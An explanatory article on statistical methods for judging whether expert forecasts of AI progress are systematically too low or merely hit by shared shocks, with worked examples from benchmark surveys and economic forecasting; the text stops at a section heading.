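# Testing whether experts underpredict AI progress when shocks run in one direction

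## Signed errors, bias and shocks

Forecast evaluation, the part of statistics that compares predictions with what later happened, has been used by economists for decades to assess forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. The same methods apply to forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), such as experts' predictions of the best score any system will reach on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by a certain date. Those forecasts have tended to be too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes more than a decade of surprises in this direction and calls the underestimation systematic. It may be, but a string of low forecasts does not establish that. The experts may have a lasting tendency to expect too little, or they may have forecast sensibly and then met several surprises, such as a surge in funding or a fall in hardware prices, that all happened to speed up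 progress.

### Measuring an error with its sign

A point forecast is a single number for an unknown future quantity, according to *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field. If an expert predicts in June 2025 that the best system will score 60% on a benchmark in June 2026, the point forecast is 60%, the target period is June 2026, and the horizon, the time between the two dates, is one year.

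Distinguishing a forecast's horizon from its target period matters because one outcome usually settles several forecasts. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, faced this issue with South Korea's central bank, which publishes forecasts for the current half-year and the two after it, and revises them several times. When the statistics office announces inflation for one half-year, the errors of all the earlier forecasts for it, made zero to five quarters ahead, become known at once. Anything unusual about that half-year can affect all of those errors. The same is true of a 2026 benchmark score that people forecast in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

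The signed error is the outcome minus the forecast:

e = y − f

where y is the outcome and f the forecast. If the June 2026 score turns out to be 75%, the error is +15 points, and the plus sign means that progress was faster than forecast. This is the order of subtraction in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, a survey of error measures, but plenty of forecasters subtract the other way. CBO (2023), the US Congressional Budget Office's review of its own record, is an example. In January 2017 the office projected average growth of 2.2% for the following two years, growth came in at 2.6%, and the review enters the error as −0.4 points. With outcome minus forecast it is +0.4. Anyone who compares studies has to check this first.

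Errors in forecast dates also need their sign reversed. If an expert expects a milestone in 2030 and developers reach it in 2027, outcome minus forecast is −3 years even though progress was faster than expected, so the error should be counted as +3. The same reversal applies to any quantity that falls as AI improves, such as a system's rate of mistakes. A positive error then always means that the forecaster expected too little progress.

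### Leaning and missing

The simplest summary of many signed errors is their average. Because misses in opposite directions cancel, the average measures whether forecasts lean to one side, but it is a poor guide to how far off they usually are. To measure that, evaluators drop the signs and average the sizes, which gives the average absolute error. An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Two forecasters both predict the scores on four benchmarks.

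| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | | |
| Ana's forecast | 28 | 62 | 52 | 78 | | |
| Ana's error | +12 | −12 | +8 | −8 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben's forecast | 37 | 48 | 56 | 67 | | |
| Ben's error | +3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +3 | 3 |

Ana's forecasts are inaccurate but unbiased, while Ben's are fairly accurate but always too low. Most people would prefer Ben's. If the pattern lasts, they could also improve his forecasts by adding three points to each, whereas Ana's have no such simple correction.

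Squared errors mix the two properties, because the average squared error equals the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the errors (their spread around that average). For Ben this is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, so nearly all of his small squared error comes from bias. For Ana it is 0 + 104, so all of hers comes from spread. CBO normally uses the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, to express the uncertainty of its current projections. When the average error reaches 0.3 times the root mean square error, CBO switches to another measure of spread, because bias then makes up too much of the root mean square error.

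Accuracy scores for probabilities also do not show the direction of an error. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is usually better, though Petropoulos and colleagues add a minus sign so that higher is better. In the usual form, the score is 0.49 both for a forecast that was too cautious about progress, giving 30% to a milestone that developers then reached, and for one that was too bold, giving 70% to a milestone they failed to reach.

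A forecaster can therefore have a good Brier score even if their errors lean in one direction. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten milestones, all of which happen, has an excellent average score of 0.04 but an average signed error of +0.2. Someone who gives 50% to each of ten milestones, five of which happen, has a mediocre average score of 0.25 but an average signed error of zero.

The first of these people may not be biased, though. If 80% was the right probability each time and the milestones were independent, all ten would still happen about once in nine tries. The average signed error describes only the forecasts someone has scored. Bias is the *expected* signed error, which is what would remain if the world could run many times over and luck averaged out, so nobody observes it directly. The textbook chapter *Error measures* makes this point for the extreme case of a single forecast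 error, which can't distinguish bad luck from a bad method.

### Three parts of an error

A short equation separates what the average signed error runs together. For forecaster i and target period t,

e(i,t) = b(i) + c(t) + u(i,t)

The first term, b, is the forecaster's bias. It carries over from one target period to the next, although it may differ between short and long horizons. The second, c, is the common shock, an event that nobody could have predicted and that pushed everyone's error in the same direction. The last, u, is individual noise, such as a misread question, a hasty guess or a mistaken hunch.

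*Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) observes that professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank tend to overstate or understate growth together, and attributes this to their reliance on the same public information. It models their errors in much the same way, as a bias, common factors and an individual remainder, but a common factor can affect some forecasters more than others. CBO likewise found that its large overestimates typically fell in the same periods as those of the White House and private forecasters.

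This has an awkward consequence for surveys. Asking more people shrinks the noise, since one person's hunch offsets another's. It does nothing to c, which is the same for everyone. With a thousand experts and one target year, the average error is very nearly the average bias plus that year's shock, and the survey cannot show how much of the total belongs to each. Only more target periods, or evidence of some other kind, can help. (Estimating the three parts from data comes later.)

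### What makes something a shock

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) notes that shocks such as financial crises and natural disasters are by definition unpredictable. Whether an event counts as a shock therefore depends on when the forecast was made. Suppose a panel makes its forecast on 1 March. A chipmaker announced a large price cut on 1 February and announces another, which no one foresaw, on 1 April. Only the April cut is a shock, because the panel could have known about the February cut, even if none of its members had read about it. If a panel regularly overlooks such news, and the news mostly points towards faster progress, its forecasts will be biased towards slower progress.

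In *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, Runkle and Keane test whether forecasters made correct use of the relevant information they had. If they did, their errors should not be predictable from that information. It is debatable whose information counts. An employee of an AI company may know about a training run that an outside professor could not have heard of, so the same event can be a shock to the professor but not to the employee.

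An event can also be only partly surprising. Suppose a funding surge had a one-in-five chance of happening and would add 10 points to a score. A forecast of the average outcome should already include 2 points for it, so the shock is +8 if the surge comes and −2 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these shocks average zero. This holds in general, because the forecast should include any part of a shock that could be expected. Over enough repetitions, shocks therefore cancel out, leaving bias in the average error.

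With only a few years of data, a one-sided run, meaning a series of shocks or errors that all have the same sign, can easily occur by chance. Three independent shocks, each as likely to be positive as negative, are all positive one time in eight.

In AI, such shocks can come from funding, hardware prices or algorithms. Funding and hardware prices determine how much computation developers can buy to train a system. If funding doubles and the price of a unit of computation halves, they can buy four times as much. Better training methods and model designs get more ability out of the same computation. An input surprise is the gap between the actual and expected value of one of these drivers. It is not necessarily a shock in the strict sense. A forecaster may have expected too little funding because the signs were hidden, which is a shock, or because they habitually underestimate funding, which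 is a bias.

### One record, two stories

Imagine a benchmark on which the best system scores 30% on 1 January of year 1. On that day, a panel forecasts the best score at the end of years 1, 2 and 3. All three forecasts turn out too low.

| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's forecast | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Outcome | 44 | 58 | 72 |
| Signed error | +4 | +8 | +12 |

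One possible explanation is that the evidence available on 1 January pointed to gains of 14 points a year, but the panel's members trimmed the forecast to 10 because they felt 14 would look reckless in print. In this case, nothing unexpected happened afterwards, so the errors are entirely bias. The bias grows with the horizon because the members trimmed every year's gain.

In the other account, the evidence on 1 January pointed to gains of 10 points a year, and the panel forecast exactly that. In mid-January an unexpected investor put a huge sum into the field, developers bought more computation, and the yearly gain rose to 14 points and stayed there. The bias is zero, and a single shock produced all three errors because all three forecasts were made before the investment.

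The errors exactly fit both explanations and any mixture of them, such as a panel that trimmed two points a year and then met a smaller surge worth another two. A common rule of thumb cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Error measures* describes a tracking signal, the sum of the errors divided by their average absolute size, and reports that a value persistently outside ±4 counts as evidence of bias. Here the signal is 24 / 8 = 3. When all errors have the same sign, it equals the number of errors, whatever their size or cause. Two more target years affected by the same surge would therefore raise it to 5, past the threshold, even without bias.

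### What to do with the next forecast

The choice between the stories matters most for the panel's next forecast. At the start of year 4, the score is 72 and the panel has to forecast one year ahead. If its members habitually trim their forecasts, they will write 82 when the evidence supports 86, and someone who knows the habit should add 4 points. In the funding story, the members have seen the money arrive and taken the faster pace into account, so they write 86. Adding 4 points to that forecast gives 90, which is higher than the evidence supports. A past shock does not justify the correction that a bias does, because there is no reason to expect another shock of the same sign.

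The shock's lasting effects still belong in the new forecast, and a panel that went on assuming 10 points a year would be making a new mistake. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that this was part of what went wrong in Britain. They find that unpredictable shocks explain some of the failure, but that slow reactions also contributed, because a succession of large and growing one-step-ahead errors with the same sign contains enough information to estimate that a trend has changed. Repeated errors are therefore harder to excuse as bad luck. If the imaginary panel had made a new forecast every January and still assumed the old pace in year 3, the surge would no longer explain the miss.

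Correcting a real bias can improve forecasts. Seong and Lee tried several corrections on the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts, using only its past forecasts and the outcomes, and these generally improved accuracy. The forecasts lean towards the bank's inflation target, so they tend to be too high when inflation is below the target and too low when it is above. These errors can cancel in a plain average, which can hide the bias. Eva and Winkler set a stricter standard, requiring that a bias predict errors outside the data used to find it. Many of the biases that economists have reported do badly on this test, but the tendency of interest rate forecasts to err in one direction is among the few that pass.

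Real forecast errors may well reflect both bias and shocks. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes around half of that miss to the later rise in energy prices, much of it after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. But the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were still too low after 2022, which the external shocks cannot fully explain. The Bank's staff suspect that higher prices pushed up wages, which pushed up prices again, and that firms and workers may also now set prices and pay differently. They have changed how their models treat energy and plan further work on wages and prices.

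## Turning AI forecasts into errors that can be averaged

Forecasts about AI come in different units. Some people predict a benchmark score. Others predict the length of tasks AI systems will be able to finish, the chance of a milestone by some deadline, or the date it will arrive. The difference between forecast and outcome is in percentage points for a benchmark score and in months for an arrival date, so an evaluator can't average the two directly. The evaluator first has to choose a scale for each kind of forecast, and that choice can change whether experts appear to underpredict progress.

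### Choosing a scale

The obvious unit for benchmark scores is the percentage point. It treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 90% to 95%, although the first removes a tenth of a system's failures and the second removes half. The logit allows for this by stretching the ends of the scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The error is then the logit of the outcome minus the logit of the forecast. The rise from 50% to 55% is worth 0.20 and the rise from 90% to 95% is worth 0.75. Points suit a question about the score itself, and logits suit a question about the ability behind it. It is sensible to compute both, because a lean that appears on only one scale is fragile.

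Some quantities grow by multiples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a system can complete with a given rate of success. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its panel expected the longest task at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. If the outcome is twice the forecast, the error is +3.4 hours, but if it is half the forecast, the error is only −1.7 hours. Someone who errs by a factor of two equally often in each direction would seem to lean towards slow progress. The log ratio removes this asymmetry:

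e = ln(y / f)

Twice the forecast now gives +0.69 and half the forecast gives −0.69.

For a yes/no question, the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability, so a 70% forecast has an error of +0.3 if the milestone happens and −0.7 if it doesn't. Every forecast between 0% and 100% has a nonzero error, so a single error means little. The sum of the errors is easier to interpret because it equals the number of milestones that happened minus the number the forecaster expected.

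When forecasts are dates, a milestone that arrives earlier than forecast counts as a positive error. A two-year miss is more serious for a milestone expected in three years than for one expected in thirty, and the log ratio of the expected wait to the actual wait accounts for this. A milestone that hasn't arrived yet has no date error, which is a serious problem.

Errors measured in logits and errors measured in months still can't be averaged directly. One way to pool them is to divide each error by the forecaster's own stated uncertainty. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time-horizon estimate at 50% success for the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of roughly 40. That range is lopsided in hours but nearly even in natural logarithms, where it extends 0.47 below the median and 0.51 above. In a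 normal distribution those percentiles lie 0.84 standard deviations from the median, so her standard deviation is about 0.58. An outcome of 48 hours would be a log error of 0.69, or 1.2 of her standard deviations.

Another way is to record where the outcome falls in the forecaster's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If the forecasts are unbiased and state their uncertainty correctly, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy applied this to 69 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, after reversing those on which a lower number meant faster progress. It found no bias overall. But the forecasts had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and numbers of research papers, and these opposite leans had cancelled. (Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly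 run scientific simulations, so they may have little to do with AI.)

A forecaster who states too narrow a range gets a larger standardised error for the same miss, so the average standardised error reflects overconfidence as well as bias. The unstandardised errors are therefore worth keeping too.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey that shows how these choices work out on real forecasts. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions for 31 December 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In total, 421 people took part, and every question was optional. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, helped analyse the results. The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of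 all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were not a cross-section of experts, and they probably expected faster progress than most experts did.

In four of the questions, respondents forecast the best percentage score on a benchmark. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). The forecast in each row below is the median of the respondents' own medians.

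| | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| Average | | | +6.6 | +0.27 |
| t | | | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The last row gives t, the average divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance. In points, the four errors have a standard deviation of 12.1. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 6.0, so t is 6.6 / 6.0, or 1.1. With only four observations, t would have to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −13 to +26 points, so these results are consistent with no bias and also with a very large one.

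Having 421 respondents hardly helps, because they all forecast the same four outcomes. Even the t of 1.1 is probably too high, since it was calculated as if the benchmarks were independent, but the same year's events affected all of them.

The average also depends heavily on Cybench. Without it, the mean error falls to +2.1 points, or +0.02 in logits. Part of the Cybench error arose because the organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If the right figure had raised the median forecast by the same 10 points, the average error across the four benchmarks would be about +4. Based on respondents' comments, Epoch AI suggests that the error also arose because some didn't extrapolate earlier scores and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The second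 cause is a mistake about what companies would report rather than what their systems could do.

FrontierMath has the smallest error in the table, at +0.7, but its median combines forecasts from two groups whose medians were both wrong. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%, which was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median after it was around 10 points too high. Evaluators should group forecasts by the date people made them, even within a seven-week survey.

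Outcomes can be uncertain too. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error from +6.3 to +12.6. The benchmark's maintainers had also revised most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score came from a somewhat different test than the one people had forecast.

The survey's other questions need other scales. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, assigns 0 to the code a system starts with and 1 to an expert's reference solution, and scores can go above 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome 1.13, a log ratio of +0.03. Respondents also predicted what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the answer was 0.625%. In points this error is only −1.4, smaller than three of the four benchmark errors. In logits it is −1.18,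 larger than any of them, because the forecast was more than three times too high. It concerns public opinion and not AI progress, so it doesn't belong in the average on either scale. (Nor does the survey's large underestimate of AI companies' revenue, which has its own section later.)

The yes/no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. All three ratings were raised, so the errors are +0.40, +0.70 and +0.35. The probabilities add up to 1.55 expected increases, compared with the three that happened. If the probabilities had been right and the events independent, all three would have happened about one time in nine. This is at most suggestive evidence of underprediction, particularly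 since a single company made all three ratings.

Even a clear average error would not describe every forecaster. Cotra, who came third, reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3.

### Ceilings

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. If a panel forecasts 95%, its error (the actual score minus the forecast) can be as low as −95 points but no higher than +5, however fast AI improves. Errors therefore shrink as scores approach 100%, and a few badly written test questions can decide whether an error is positive or negative. An evaluator who follows one benchmark for years might conclude that forecasters had learned from their mistakes, when the 100% limit had only reduced how far their forecasts could fall below the actual score.

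The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of them, which leaves about 82 problems extremely hard or impossible to solve as written. If no system could solve those problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the survey's median forecast of 88% was bound to be too high. However, systems can pass some of the flawed problems by reproducing memorised solutions that were published, and OpenAI found signs of this in every leading model it tested.

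Epoch AI puts the practical ceiling on SWE-bench Verified nearer 90%. To account for a ceiling c, evaluators can replace the usual logit formula with ln(p / (c − p)). With c at 90% for SWE-bench Verified and 100% elsewhere, the error on SWE-bench grows from −0.55 to −1.60 because the forecast was close to the new limit. The average over the four benchmarks then drops from +0.27 to +0.01, although no forecast or outcome has changed. Evaluators should therefore choose the ceiling before they see the results, and report the average with and without benchmarks that are close to it.

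Forecasters can also overlook ceilings. The maximum scores on RE-Bench's seven problems average 1.82, according to Epoch AI, and some respondents predicted more than that. Forecasts above the maximum can only produce negative errors, which could hide underprediction elsewhere.

### Milestones that have not happened yet

Date forecasts have a different problem, which can make unbiased forecasters look as if they expect too little progress. Suppose 100 milestones are each equally likely to arrive in any of the next five years, and 20 arrive in each year. A forecaster who knows these odds predicts year 3 for all of them.

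| Year of arrival | Milestones | Error in years | Average error if scored at the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +2 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 20 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 20 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 20 | −2 | 0 |

By the end of year 2, 40 milestones have been reached, all of them earlier than forecast, by an average of a year and a half. Scoring only these makes the forecasts seem to underpredict progress, because the 60 milestones that would balance them haven't happened yet. This false bias disappears only when the last milestone is reached.

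Yes/no forecasts have the same problem when an event can settle a question before its deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. When he scored only the questions with a known answer, the forecasts looked too low at every date until all the deadlines had passed. He then examined 2,018 settled questions on Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the day he collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

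The AI Digest survey mostly avoids this, because the organisers wrote the questions in advance and gave them all the same deadline. The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings are an exception. They could be settled as "yes" as soon as OpenAI raised a rating, but as "no" only at the deadline, and OpenAI replaced its rating system before then, in April 2025. It had already raised the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, so those two questions could be settled as "yes". It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before any increase, so that question ended without an answer. The other two questions would probably have ended the same way if OpenAI had not already raised those ratings.

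Lehmann's remedy is to include only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding answers that are already known. Inclusion then depends on when a question was due, not on what happened. The same rule works for forecasts that give only a median date. Among all milestones whose median date has passed, about half should have arrived by that date.

Forecasts that give a probability for each year can be tested earlier. In the table's example, the forecaster gives every milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of year 2, so 40 of the 100 should have arrived by then. Exactly 40 have, so the error is correctly zero. Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, uses the same logic. It treats a patient who is still alive at the end of a study as evidence of a longer life instead of leaving them out. Similarly, a milestone that has arrived counts towards the probability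 the forecaster gave to that date, and one that has not yet arrived counts towards the probability of a later date. Lehmann points out that survival analysis usually follows one population, whereas forecasts may concern unrelated events. Each milestone therefore needs its own distribution.

### Do AI models date discoveries too late?

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to estimate the dates of scientific advances that became public after the models' training data ended. All six tended to answer too late, with median errors ranging from +4 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to +26 months for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues conclude that the lateness is systematic.

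But they built the date questions from advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, so the set excludes any advance that a model expected in 2025 but that still hasn't happened. Even unbiased models would therefore tend to look late.

The detail in the questions makes this worse. One question was when researchers would show that two drugs acting on an opioid receptor in a particular way could strengthen painkillers in mice without worsening certain side effects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, 47 months after the result appeared in December 2025. That may still have been a reasonable forecast, because most findings described this precisely in advance won't appear by 2029, and many never will.

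Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that always guesses the average date of the advances in the set. On a scale where a miss of d months earns e^(−0.1d), the rule scored 0.857 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. The rule scored higher because the average date depends on when the set ends, which the models were not told. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so all the advances it had to predict fell within the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026. A guess of the middle month is never more than three months off, and always guessing it would score about 0.85 if the advances were spread evenly.

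Some of the evidence avoids this problem. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 both finished training before the first advance in the set, so they were tested on the same advances, selected in the same way. The 22-month gap between their median errors therefore reflects a difference between the models, though it doesn't show which is less biased. On yes/no questions, which included altered claims that counted as false, GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes" while most of the others leaned towards "no", so those answers don't show a general pessimism about progress.

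Wu and colleagues also wrote some questions before the answers were known, which is a better design. In April 2026, they told six models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 79.6%, and asked when it would reach 83%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than all six had predicted. This is only one outcome, and it was available to report because it came so soon. The models may well expect advances later than they happen. To find out, researchers would need to list milestones in advance, ask for the probability of each by a fixed date, and score the whole list on that date, including the milestones that were not reached.

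### Bias and overconfidence

Forecasters who miss often may be biased or overconfident. An evaluator can distinguish the two by counting how many outcomes fall above and below the forecasters' stated intervals. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, with 10% of outcomes above it and 10% below.

| | Outcome above the interval | Inside | Outcome below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
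| Correct 80% intervals | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Intervals about half as wide as they should be | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Intervals of the right width, centred too low | 28% | 70% | 2% |

The last row assumes normally distributed outcomes and a bias of 0.7 standard deviations. Outcomes fall above the interval 28 times for every 2 times they fall below it, which clearly indicates bias. Anyone who counted only hits would see 70% coverage and might diagnose mild overconfidence instead. Moving the intervals up would correct the bias, which widening them would hide.

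Overconfidence can show before any outcome is known. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was about the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) explains that the readers' intervals on this question were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them, so many readers must be wrong. He saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. He had not yet graded the answers, so his results cannot show whether readers expected too much progress or too little.

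Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better. Among those who gave 80% intervals, the interval contained the outcome 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench, an average of about 81%. (The OSWorld figure may rest on the score that Epoch AI later corrected.) Epoch AI's figures do not show whether the intervals that missed were too low or too high. On Cybench, though, the outcome was 20 points above the median forecast, so most of the misses were probably too low. On FrontierMath the median was almost exactly right, and the misses were probably too low among people who answered before o3 and too high among those who answered after it.

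## Testing whether the average error is zero when forecasters share the same shocks

The t-statistic of 1.1 for the AI Digest survey assumes that the four benchmark errors are independent, but the same year's events affected them all. Every standard test for bias has this problem. The tests are simple, but it is hard to work out how many independent surprises a set of forecasts contains, which is usually far fewer than the number of forecasts.

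### The basic tests

The t-test uses the statistic already calculated for the AI Digest survey:

t = ē / (s / √n)

where ē is the average of n signed errors and s is their standard deviation. If the forecasts are unbiased and the errors independent, t falls outside ±2 about 5% of the time in a large sample. With few errors the limits are wider (±2.8 for five errors, ±3.2 for four) because s is itself uncertain.

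A regression of the errors on a constant gives the same answer, since the estimated constant is the average error. Seong and Lee started with this regression, known as the Holden–Peel test, for the Bank of Korea's forecasts. They then replaced the single constant with two, one for periods when inflation was below the bank's target and one for when it was above, and found biases in opposite directions. The same method would suit the Metaculus questions on which forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power.

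The choice of years can matter more than the formula. *An Evaluation of Recent Macroeconomic Forecast Errors* (Schuh, 2001) examines the average forecasts of US economic growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of about 40 people. Errors are again outcomes minus forecasts.

| Period | Years | Average error (points) | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 5 | +1.93 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
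| 1969–2000 | 32 | +0.30 | 1.82 | 0.9 |

The forecasts for the last five years alone show a large and highly significant lean towards slow growth, but the full record shows no significant lean. The average error in the 27 years before 1996 is almost exactly zero, so the full record's average error of +0.30 comes entirely from the last five years.

Schuh examined 1996–2000 because forecasters had just missed in the same direction five years running. The 5% limits are valid only if the evaluator chose the years without knowing the errors. If each year's error were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a 32-year record would still have about a 65% chance of containing at least five consecutive errors with the same sign. The errors of the late 1990s were also unusually large, so chance alone doesn't fully explain them, but a t of 5.1 overstates the evidence. A record of AI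 forecasts that begins in the year progress started to surprise people has the same problem.

Schuh also used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up the errors over time and signals bias if the total leaves a band that it would rarely leave by chance. When the sum started in 1984, the total for growth forecasts left the band only slightly, in 1999, and it stayed inside when the sum started a couple of years earlier or later.

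The sign test uses only the direction of each error, so a single large error cannot dominate the result. If positive and negative errors are equally likely, five errors all have the same sign one time in 16, and six do so one time in 32. A two-sided test therefore needs at least six errors to reach significance at the 5% level, even when all have the same sign. In the AI Digest survey, three of the four benchmark errors were positive. Three or more positives out of four would happen by chance 31% of the time.

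However, the sign test tests whether the median error is zero, not the average error. The earlier forecast that correctly allowed for a one-in-five chance of a funding surge, with an error of either +8 or −2, is unbiased but too high four times out of five. Probability forecasts have the same problem, because someone who correctly gives 80% to each of many milestones will have a positive error on four-fifths of them.

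The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, named after the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, also checks whether errors depend on the forecast:

y = α + βf + v

where y is the outcome, f the forecast and v the part of the outcome that the line does not fit. If forecasts are unbiased at every level, α is 0 and β is 1, and an F-test checks both conditions together. Suppose experts forecast scores of 20%, 40% and 60% on three benchmarks and the outcomes are 30%, 40% and 50%. The average error is zero, but the regression gives α = 20 and β = 0.5, because the low forecasts were too low and the high forecasts too high.

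Forecasts can therefore fail the joint test without being consistently too high or consistently too low. Schuh's regression for short-term interest rates had a constant of 2.28 and a slope of 0.57, significantly different from 0 and 1. With those estimates, forecasts above about 5.3% tended to be too high and those below it too low. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, calls the joint test a weak test of whether forecasters use information well, because unbiased predictions can still be far from the best available.

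The regression can also indicate bias where there is none. *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Webb, 1987) simulated 1,000 random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. Each walk had 100 observations to forecast, and the forecast was always the previous value, which is the best possible forecast. The F-test should have rejected unbiasedness for about 50 of the walks at the 5% level, but it did so for 189, and for another 139 at the 10% level.

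This happened because the series was a random walk, not because of common shocks. A random walk can drift far from where it began and never return, so the regression's constant and slope describe only the stretch of data used to fit them and don't apply to the future. The t-test on the errors would have avoided this problem, because Webb's errors were just the walk's independent steps. Many AI measures also keep drifting, usually upwards, so an evaluator who wants to use the regression on them should compare forecast gains with actual gains rather than forecast levels with actual levels.

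### Overlapping horizons

Suppose a panel forecasts every quarter how good AI systems will be one year later. Forecasts made in January and April cover nine of the same months, so a surprise in June affects the errors of both. Two years of surveys therefore produce eight errors that are not independent.

The size of the problem is easy to work out if the surprises in different quarters are independent and each has variance σ². A one-year error contains four of them, so its variance is 4σ². Two forecasts made one quarter apart share three surprises and have a covariance of 3σ². At two quarters apart the covariance is 2σ², at three it is σ², and at four it is zero. For a long record of n errors, the variance of the average is approximately

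Var(ē) ≈ (1/n) × [γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + 2γ(3)]

where γ(k) is the covariance between errors k quarters apart. This comes to (4 + 6 + 4 + 2)σ²/n, or 16σ²/n. The ordinary formula uses only the first term and gives 4σ²/n. The true standard error is therefore twice the ordinary one, and an apparent t of 2.5 is really 1.25. In general, if each forecast looks h survey intervals ahead, the ordinary t is too large by a factor of √h. For monthly surveys with a one-year horizon the factor is about 3.5.

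Real surprises differ in variance, so economists estimate the covariances from the errors. The usual method, from Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, gives less weight to covariances at longer gaps, which ensures that the estimated variance is never negative. It works well with long records, but with only a few years of data the estimated covariances are unreliable and the standard errors tend to be too small.

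Choosing forecasts that don't overlap is safer. Schuh used one forecast a year, made at the end of the previous year. Zarnowitz used surveys in which people forecast the current quarter and the next four, and he split each long forecast into separate quarterly changes. The imaginary panel's forecasts, which were too low by 4, 8 and 12 points at the end of years 1, 2 and 3, can be split in the same way. Its forecasts of each year's gain were too low by 4 points, so the first year's miss no longer counts three times. But splitting doesn't remove the effect of a lasting shock. If one investment in January of year 1 raised the pace in all three years, the three errors still have a single cause.

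### Why 400 forecasters can count for fewer than two

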